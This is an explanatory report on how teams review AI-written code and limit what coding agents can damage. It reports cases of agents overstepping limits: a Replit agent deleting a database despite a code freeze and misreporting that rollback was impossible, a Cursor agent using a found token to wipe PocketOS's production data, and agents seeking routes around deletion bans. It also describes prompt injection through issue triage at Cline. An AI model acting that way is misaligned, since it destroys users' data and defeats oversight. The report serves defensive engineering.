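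*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how much it changed in the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

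| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of the increase came from AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

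The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase. The number that reviewers commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

Merge and revert rates nevertheless stayed roughly flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or automated review, which expanded at the same time, may have caught the same faults. It may also be that more faults got through, but nobody had found them yet or people repaired them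 with ordinary changes instead of reverts. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and point out that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge more.

To distinguish between these explanations, a company could have people review a random half of its low-risk changes, then count the faults in both halves some months later. Without such a trial, flat revert rates are a poor reason to cut human review, especially at a company that hasn't added automated review.

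### Approval without inspection

A good small change may need no comment, so silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. But several larger datasets also suggest that people look less closely as agents write more. *CodeReviewBench* cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when pull requests rose 23 percent and review comments rose 0.35 percent. In its own sample of 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, more than half had no human comment or commit after that review. The developer may have read the tool's comments and dismissed them, or never opened them.

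*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The typical rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappears when the analysis gives every contributor equal weight, so a few busy contributors probably cause it. The review rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of these people already worked with little review. In repositories that stayed active throughout, their rate fell less, to about 40 percent.

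Newcomers may get less scrutiny when they use AI, although they know the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that projects accepted them faster from people who don't own the code than from core members. Pull requests written without AI showed the opposite pattern.

Other results suggest that reviewers do inspect agents' work when they have time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although projects merged them faster. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than others of the same size and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge. AI-generated code can also be harder to review. In a survey by the code-analysis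 company Sonar, cited in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, 38 percent of developers said it takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within one week in March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment. On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted a normally optional weekly operations meeting to the outages and asked staff to attend.

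The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting. According to the copy of its report on SoylentNews, the note describes a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and lists "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the newspaper, somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The SoylentNews copy also attributes a new rule to Treadwell: engineers below senior level "will now require" a senior colleague's approval for any change they make with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also presents the rule as new. Another copy of the report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, lacks the words "will now", so it could be describing an existing practice.

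Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the error spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. The company also says reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

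Internal documents nevertheless describe some stricter approvals. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop, with fuller documentation and additional approvals. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures cover about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. Amazon's denial may fit these reports if the extra approvals depend on the system and not on whether an engineer used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with the rule attributed to Treadwell, and outsiders can't tell whether Amazon dropped that rule, never adopted it or describes it differently.

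If Amazon's account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI, because a person made the change, acting on outdated advice from an AI. A reviewer who saw only the code might have missed the problem too. Reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it if they had asked where the advice came from and how old its source was. Asking this is just as useful when the outdated advice comes from a colleague.

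Senior sign-off also takes up the time of a company's scarcest staff. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* relays the newspaper's count of more than 30,000 lay-offs since October 2025 and an employee's complaint that problems were piling up. Amazon denies that the job cuts caused more outages and says it had already made peer review mandatory for access to production after an incident involving its Kiro coding agent. The case shows that Amazon's managers were worried, but it does not show that sign-off works, because there are no figures on how many faults the extra approvals caught or how long they took.

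In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) published the accompanying memo on 27 October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, and Bishop (2026) reported on the guidelines a week later in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. The memo recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", mainly because they have little connection to the results that matter. It also warns that using these counts as targets could raise costs and make software more complex, but says they have so far accompanied good results. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* adds that engineers may conclude that a tool doesn't help with their work, which the memo describes as "a finding, not a failing".

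The warning about targets applies to review, because a reviewer whose manager counts reviews does best by approving quickly without comment. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which showed the doubling of output but not the approvals given without comment.

### Assigning review time

A team with limited reviewing time should spend most of it on changes where a mistake would do the most harm. The harm depends on the change's reach, which is the number of people and systems a fault would affect, and its reversibility, which is how completely the team could undo it. A rollback can restore an old version of the program, but it can't recall an invoice already sent. The table gives starting values for the billing service, and the team should adjust these values as it learns where faults occur.

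| Review | Reach | Reversibility | Example | Reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | One screen or internal tool | A rollback restores everything | Wording on the payment page | One person reads the change and the check results (5 minutes) |
| Standard | One feature or group of customers | Some data needs repair after a rollback | A new way to save draft invoices | One person who knows the code reads the tests first, then follows one example through the program (30 minutes) |
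| Deep | All customers, or other systems | Nobody can fully undo it | Tax rounding, payments, deleting records | Two people, one of whom knows the business rule, work out the expected results themselves and compare old invoices (1 hour each) |

If a change's reach and reversibility put it in different rows, it gets the deeper review. A change of more than about 300 lines should move down one row or, better, go back to the agent to be split into parts that a person can follow. Small size never justifies a lighter review, because a few lines are enough to get tax rounding wrong. Several small pull requests for the same ticket count as one change, so splitting the work doesn't avoid the deeper review.

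People should decide in advance which files and systems belong in each row, and a program can then assign the review automatically. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't choose the review, because if it has misunderstood the tax rule, it will also misjudge the risk.

If 20 of the 40 monthly changes need a light review, 14 a standard one and 6 a deep one, reviewers will spend just under 21 hours on them. Spending half an hour on every change would take 20 hours, but changes to the tax rules would get no more attention than changes to wording. If agents double the number of changes, the same mix of reviews will take about 41 hours. A team with only 25 hours a month for review can handle about 48 changes, so it should limit how many pull requests its agents open rather than shorten its reviews.

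The team should also measure whether its reviewers find faults. It can tell them that it runs such tests, then put 20 known faults from its own history into realistic pull requests over several months, and block those pull requests from merging. If reviewers miss 14 of the faults, they are either too hurried or don't know the code well enough, and requiring a second approval from equally hurried people won't fix that.

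## Limiting what an unattended agent can damage

Tests and reviewers will let some faulty changes, such as the wrong tax rounding, reach users, so a team has to limit how much harm its agent can do. The agent can also take a destructive action while it is fixing something. If an invoice run fails, for example, it might delete the table of invoices and build a new one without opening a pull request for anyone to review. And an outsider can steer the agent by putting instructions in text it reads, which programmers call prompt injection. A customer's complaint might tell the agent to send over another customer's invoices, and the agent may obey.

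Each danger needs its own limits. A rollback removes a faulty change, but it doesn't bring back a deleted database table or recall data that has left the company.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

The most disputed destructive action took place at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the system ran. Service was interrupted for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineers, who didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

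Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

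Both accounts suggest that the role had too many permissions and that the agent could use it without anyone else's approval. AWS's response fits this reading, since it made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, added staff training. The Stack notes that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

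Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. The misconfigured role would also have let an engineer delete the live environment, but an engineer would probably have hesitated first. Excess permissions may therefore be more dangerous when an agent has them than when a person does.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment. The Financial Times linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second incident did occur, but outsiders can't tell what part AI played in it. Amazon made a similar distinction between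 AI and user error after its retail outages in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

In November 2026 Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote that an agent should have no more permissions than its operator, and often far fewer. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* discusses his post alongside reports from earlier in the year that swarms of AI agents had breached computer systems and evaded safeguards. Garman wants companies to prevent such incidents with engineered limits instead of relying on an emergency stop.

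### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building a program on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. In posts that The Stack quotes, he reported that the agent had deleted his entire database. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. In a later post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and that he had got the data back.

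Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live production data. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The code freeze had failed because it was only an instruction. With separate databases, an agent working on the program cannot reach the live data, even if it ignores instructions.

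An agent can still find such a route, as one did in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's machine and used it to delete the production database with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The founder said this took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

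Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main events. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also issues tokens for a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup made the broad token the easiest to create. People who deleted a database in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

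The deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies at another site. It restored the data within days, although its first replies suggested that it couldn't recover anything, according to Tom's Hardware. It now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those of backups. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but it also admits its own mistakes, which makes its account more credible.

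### When a stranger can write the ticket

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can't always tell them apart. Automatic triage is especially exposed because the agent has to read whatever people send. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public project. A private tracker is only somewhat safer, because staff copy customers' emails into it. If the agent holds credentials while it reads, an outsider may be able to get the agent to use them.

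This happened to Cline, an open-source coding agent. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the project began automatic triage on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and an agent that could run commands would analyse it. The triage job could only read the code and write to issues, but the project hadn't fully separated it from the job that published new versions.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. The team did not act until he made it public 39 days later. It then removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

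On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. The tool hadn't changed, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, but whoever did this could have used the same access to deliver something much worse.

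Cline has abandoned AI triage and says any future version will be read-only and unable to run commands. It now publishes with short-lived credentials, and it tests old credentials rather than trusting a management page to show whether they still work. A triage agent needs similar limits from the start, because the team may take weeks to act on a warning.

Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios containing hostile text. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models when a second model also checked their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded in a comparable mode and 19 percent with full access. OpenAI has since updated the checking mode. The attacks were originally tuned against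 an older Claude model, so the test didn't obviously favour Claude.

Even so, an agent with no failures in 72 scenarios could still be vulnerable in up to 4 percent of such scenarios, at 95 percent confidence. Repeating each scenario adds little evidence because the results tend to be the same. An attacker can also file as many issues as they like. The team should therefore give a triage agent only the permissions it would give a stranger.

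### Separate credentials for reading, proposing and deploying

A team can split the agent's work among three credentials, so that someone who misleads the agent at one step can't use the permissions it has at the other steps. The table shows one way to split the work for the billing service.

| Job | The credential allows | It doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: triage and diagnosis | Reading the code, the ticket and selected logs; posting a comment for staff | Running commands, reading passwords, sending anything outside the tracker |
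| Proposing: writing a fix | Editing a separate copy of the code, running tests on invented data, opening a pull request | Changing the main version, reaching live data |
| Deploying: releasing a fix | Releasing a merged version that has passed the checks, or returning to the previous one | Releasing any other code, editing or deleting customers' data |

An ordinary program can do the deploying. It doesn't read tickets, so hostile text can't persuade it of anything.

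An agent can diagnose problems almost as well without write access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how AWS's Kiro team gives its own agent read-only accounts to investigate alarms. Reads make up 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require permission for the rest. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and an engineer only had to decide what to do. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that an agent can be useful in production without being able to change anything there.

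Separate credentials mainly protect against destructive actions and hostile text. They fail if an agent can get hold of a broader credential, as at PocketOS, or if two jobs share something, as at Cline. They also don't stop text from passing between agents. If the triage agent copies a hostile sentence into its summary, the agent that writes the fix will read it too, so the fix has to go through the same checks as any other. A person should approve any change to the credentials themselves. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account.

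### No standing access to production

An agent that sometimes has to act on live systems should receive a credential that covers only the task at hand and expires soon afterwards. If a billing agent needs production access twice a week for 15 minutes each time, it has that access for 0.3 percent of the week. The rest of the time, it cannot reach live data, even if it makes a mistake or an outsider takes control of it.

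An agent can still do damage before a 15-minute credential expires, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The credential should therefore permit only a specific action, such as restarting the invoice service, and exclude deletion. Waiting for access to be approved can delay an urgent repair at night, so the team should approve a few harmless actions in advance.

Blocking one route may not stop an agent. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes Brandwine, of Amazon's security team, on agents that learn they may not delete a database and then look for another way to do it. At an AWS event in December 2026, Neha Rungta described an experiment in which an agent tried to bypass restrictions to get a software package it needed, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including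 Bug-Finding Project C2*. Brandwine has had much better results from telling the agent why an action is forbidden. That is worth doing, but it is still an instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze, so the database itself should block deletion by any route.

### Isolated environments

An agent can make mistakes safely in a sandbox that contains copies of the code and invented data. Deoras, a researcher at AWS, told Fortune (2026) that without a sandbox, an agent will either be too cautious or take risky actions. A sandbox protects against destructive actions and contains an agent misled by hostile text, but only if it has no connection to real systems or data.

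A developer's Reddit post, relayed by Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), describes such a hidden connection. Claude Code had completed ten of the 11 repair tasks he gave it. The last was to rebuild a test folder, which contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to his real files. When the agent cleared the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 real files in 103 seconds, along with about 7,300 it was supposed to delete. It also damaged the local record of earlier versions, which he might otherwise have used to restore the files.

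A sandbox on a separate machine or cloud account is safer than one in a separate folder. Before using it, the team can put a worthless file among the real ones and try to delete it from inside the sandbox. If that works, the agent could delete the real files too. If it fails, the sandbox may still be connected to the real system in other ways, and the team should repeat the test whenever the setup changes. Testing in a sandbox also can't show how a change will behave with real customers, so a faulty change can still be released.

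### Approval and delay for irreversible actions

Asking a person to approve every risky command gives limited protection against destructive actions, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of them. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the company's research vendor replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

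A classifier, a second model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People answering a long stream of requests refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the classifier, and testers with no stake in the code may have been less careful than its owners. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

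People do look more closely at some requests. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. A team should therefore ask for approval rarely and state the consequence of the action in each request, for example "this deletes 214,000 invoices, and the latest backup is 16 hours old". The approver should be someone other than the engineer who is waiting for the agent to finish.

Delaying permanent deletion can limit damage even if the approver wasn't paying attention. If a deletion first hides invoices and destroys them 48 hours later, people have two days to notice that they are missing. The delay doesn't help with data that nobody looks at in that time, and it doesn't apply to actions such as sending an email or making a payment, which need approval beforehand.

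### Backups that somebody has tested

Backups let a team recover from destructive actions that the other limits didn't prevent. They don't help if the agent's credential can delete them too, so they belong in a separate account, and the team has to know that they work. In October 2026 a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a newspaper's claim that an AI agent deleted it, while the broadcaster blames "the human factor". Either way, the backup had failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

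To test its backups, a billing team can restore one to an isolated machine every month, compare the number of invoices and their total with the live system, and record how long this takes. If the company issues 1,000 invoices evenly through the day and makes a backup at midnight, a deletion at 16:00 loses about 667 of them. More frequent backups reduce that loss. Backups cannot undo a leak, so they are almost useless against hostile text that tricks an agent into sending data out.

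### A staged release in numbers

A staged release limits the damage from a faulty change by giving the new version to a small share of users first. If errors rise, a program can automatically switch those users back. All the numbers in the example here are assumptions.

Suppose 10,000 customers an hour each use the billing service's payment page once. Normally 0.1 percent of payments fail, and a faulty change would make another 2 percent fail. The team releases a new change to 5 percent of customers, or 500 an hour, so it expects 0.5 failures an hour if the change is sound and 10.5 if it is faulty.

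The alarm goes off at five failures within an hour. Ordinary failures alone would trigger it in fewer than one hour in 3,000. With the faulty change, failures average 10.5 an hour, so the fifth comes after about 29 minutes on average. Returning to the old version takes another five minutes, and by then about six customers will have run into the fault.

In general, the number of customers affected is roughly

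$$k\,\frac{f}{f+b} + f\,N\,s\,d$$

Here k is the number of failures that sets off the alarm, f is the fault rate, b is the normal failure rate, N is the number of customers per hour, s is the share of customers who get the new version, and d is the number of hours between the alarm and the return to the old version. The first part is the number of customers affected before the alarm, and the second is the number affected during the delay.

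The alarm threshold in the table is higher for larger shares, to keep false alarms below the same limit. The last column is based on an assumed response time of one hour for an on-call engineer.

| Share on the new version | Failures that set off the alarm | Average time to alarm | Affected, automatic rollback in 5 minutes | Affected, engineer responds in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 29 minutes | 6 | 15 |
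| 25% | 10 | 11 minutes | 14 | 60 |
| 100% | 23 | 7 minutes | 39 | 222 |

Releasing a change to a small share of customers makes faults slower to detect but affects far fewer customers, mainly because fewer of them use the faulty version between detection and rollback. Teams without automatic rollback therefore gain the most from starting with a small share.

The 5 percent stage can miss rare faults. If the fault hit only 0.1 percent of payments, there would be about one failure an hour during that stage, including failures from other causes, and only about an 8 percent chance of an alarm in a whole day. The fault would affect about 12 customers that day and, after the full release, 10 more every hour until somebody noticed.

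A wrong tax amount doesn't count as a failed payment. Suppose a change rounds the tax wrongly on 30 percent of the 1,000 daily invoices, and nobody notices until the accounts close 20 days later. Releasing the change to everyone at once would produce 6,000 wrong invoices. A staged release, with one day at 5 percent and 19 days at 100 percent, would produce 5,715, only 285 fewer.

To catch this, the team can calculate each of the 50 invoices in the first stage with both versions and compare the amounts before sending any invoices. About 15 would differ, and the release would stop before a wrong invoice reached a customer. If a change is meant to alter some amounts, a developer has to list them in advance.

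### Database changes that a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo the new program's changes to the data. Suppose an agent tidies the invoice table by replacing the separate columns for price and tax with one column for the total. If the new version fails, an automatic rollback would make the outage worse, because the old version can't run without the tax column. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the column but lose today's invoices.

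The usual solution is to split the change in two. The agent first adds the new column and has the program fill it along with the old ones. The team can still roll back then, because the old columns are complete. Once the new version has worked for a few weeks, a person approves a separate change that removes the old columns, since this can't be undone. The release program should refuse any other change that deletes or overwrites columns.

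Splitting the change doesn't recall invoices already sent or refund cards already charged, so for changes that affect billing, the comparison before sending is much more useful than a fast rollback.

### Caps on changes and actions

A daily cap keeps faulty changes from piling up faster than the team can notice them. The billing service's 40 changes a month come to about two per working day. If the team caps the agent at two, at most ten newer changes will have followed a fault that surfaces a week later. The cap also has to fit the staged releases. If each change spends a full working day alone in the first stage, only about 20 fit into a month. To release all 40, the team must shorten the stages or run unrelated changes side by side, which makes it harder to tell which one caused an error.

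A cap on an agent's actions can limit the damage from a mistake. The developer with the linked folders expected to lose about 7,300 files. A limit of 8,000 deletions would have saved at least 40,000 of his 48,218 real files, though not necessarily the most important ones. At PocketOS, such a limit would not have helped, because one request deleted everything. The cap should apply to the number of items destroyed, such as files or invoices, rather than the number of requests.

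A cap on the agent also doesn't restrict an outsider who has stolen a credential. Cline's intruder published the unauthorised version directly, so only a limit in the publishing system could have stopped the release. When an agent reaches its cap, the system should pause it and tell a person, who can check whether the agent had a lot of work or is repeating a mistake.

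## Deciding which changes may go through without approval

Caps and rollbacks limit the damage from a faulty change, but the team still has to decide which changes the agent may merge on its own. Some companies require a person to approve every merge. Others put agents' changes through the same checks as human changes and drop human approval for kinds of change with a good record. A few people argue for removing approval altogether and relying on monitoring and fast repair.

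### A person on every merge

The merge is the last point at which somebody who knows the unwritten rules can stop a change. The wrong fix for the €2.97 invoice passed every automatic check, but a reviewer who knew the tax rule could have rejected it in a minute. Approval also makes somebody responsible. Randall argues in *Someone still has to sign it* that auditors want one named person to be responsible for the change and a different one for the approval. If an agent merges under a shared account and nobody answers for the result, the auditor will record an exception.

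This policy doesn't have to be slow. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a compromise at Ona, which sells coding agents. An agent approves changes that meet six criteria, including fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no changes to databases, logins or infrastructure, but a person still merges every change. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. However, Stark gives no fault rates, and the person who merges a change may not have checked it.

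The policy protects users only if the reviewer pays attention. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) found that people at the web-hosting company Vercel had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. Often nobody independent reviews the changes. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests by agents, in which a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9 percent of cases. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5 percent of 268 merged pull requests in July and August 2026.

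*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that if a person has to read every line, agents can produce only as much as people can review. This problem grows with the number of changes. Meta's automatic review system handles up to 25,000 changes a day, and reviewing them by hand at 15 minutes per change would take about 780 full-time reviewers. The billing service's 24 short tickets a month take only six hours to review, so its developers have time to keep approving them.

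### Dropping approval for proven kinds of change

In an opinion piece for TechRadar, a product head at Gearset, which sells release tools, argues that agents should face the same tests, review and security checks as people, and then earn more responsibility as a new colleague does. An advantage of this policy is that permission depends on the agent's record. The team only has to judge whether its agent makes one kind of change reliably, not whether AI can write software in general.

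*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Meta's system, RADAR, treats changes differently depending on what produced them. If an ordinary program makes the same mechanical edit in thousands of places, people approve the program once. An AI agent can make a different edit each time, so each of its changes gets its own checks.

Meta's agents work from standing instructions called runbooks, such as one for removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for automatic merging only if it has produced enough merged changes to judge its record, has had few reverts and few rejections by reviewers, and has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore have different permissions if one has a history of reverts. For each change from a qualifying runbook, one model estimates the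 risk and another reads the code. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR never merges changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. At a listed company, that would probably exclude much of the code in a billing service.

### Monitoring and repair instead of approval

Sentry's *Signal* argues for relying on production data. Some faults appear only in use, such as on a browser that updated overnight or a device that nobody tested, and no reviewer can find them by reading the code. A team may therefore gain more from noticing and repairing faults quickly than from inspecting every change. In one of Sentry's examples, a release caused an error about a missing database index, and an agent at the company Factory created the index within minutes.

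*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-support software company Intercom, gives some evidence for relying on monitoring. Most of Intercom's largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected use by customers or outside suppliers, so reviewing product code couldn't have prevented them. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent while the number of deployments doubled. But Intercom still has an agent review changes before they are merged, so its results don't show that monitoring alone is enough.

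Sentry, which sells monitoring, argues for less caution than there is in its own examples. At Cursor, for example, agents diagnose crashes and propose fixes, but people review every fix.

### Where the policies disagree

The three policies make different assumptions about the cost of review, how soon faults show, and whether the team can undo them.

Review takes up the reviewer's time and also delays the change. At Vercel, changes waited an average of 29 hours to be merged after they were ready. If a change corrects a misleading error message, another day of confused customers may be worse than losing 15 minutes of a developer's time.

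Monitoring can replace approval only for changes whose faults it would detect before they do much harm. For example, it would detect a payment page that crashes in time, but not one that charges the wrong tax.

Amazon calls a decision a two-way door if it is easy to reverse and a one-way door if it isn't. According to *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's Kiro, treats optional extensions to Kiro as two-way doors, so her team ships as many as it can. She treats the way Kiro handles memory as a one-way door because users come to depend on it.

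A company can therefore use different policies for different changes. The Claude Code team, for example, varies the number of human approvals according to the risk of the change.

### Results from companies that merge without review

Several companies have published results, all favourable. They include Vercel, Intercom, Meta and Customer.io, a messaging company whose results Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The last column gives the highest true rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence.

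| Company | Changes without human review | Reported result | Highest rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.45% |
| Customer.io | More than 500 | No production incidents | 0.6% |
| Intercom (pilot) | More than 100 | No reverts | 3% |
| Meta | 331,720 | Reverts at 1/3 and incidents at 1/50 of the rate for other changes | Only ratios published |

RADAR handles the changes least likely to cause trouble, so Meta's ratios are less impressive than they look. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10 percent of changes that their risk model rates riskiest can include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent have an incident rate about 13 times lower than the riskiest 10 percent, regardless of who reviews them. A footnote may be better evidence. It seems to report that experts went through the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would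 have caught none of them, although that is easier to believe in hindsight.

Vercel has something closer to a comparison group. After it made review optional for low-risk changes, authors still requested review for 513 of them. The company later reverted two of these and none of the unreviewed changes. That difference could easily be chance, and authors may have asked for review when they were less sure of their work.

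Vercel also reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. That seems to be a share of all 1,184, including the 671 that nobody reviewed. If so, reviewers requested changes on about 2 percent of the 513 they reviewed.

Intercom says it reverts 0.53 percent of AI-written server code and 5.39 percent of human-written server code, but people probably kept the harder work for themselves. Intercom also has the same business and the same goal of doubling output as the company that He and colleagues studied, so its figures and their study may not be independent evidence.

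Data from the analytics company Faros AI, cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly, are less favourable. Organisations that use AI heavily had more than three times as many incidents per merged pull request as those that use little, and merges without review by a person or an agent rose 31.3 percent. These figures don't contradict Vercel's results, because Vercel replaced human review with an automatic assessment of every change.

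### Candidate classes

A class should be narrow enough that its changes fail in similar ways. The table gives suggestions for the billing service.

| Class | Merge without approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and internal documentation | Yes, first | No program reads them, and a correction takes minutes |
| Wording on internal screens | Yes, first | Staff notice mistakes and a rollback removes them |
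| Mechanical edits by a fixed program | Yes, after people approve the program | Every edit follows the same rule |
| New features that are switched off | Later | Nobody is exposed until a person switches the feature on, but the change must not touch existing behaviour |
| New tests | Later | A wrong test can make a wrong tax amount look correct |
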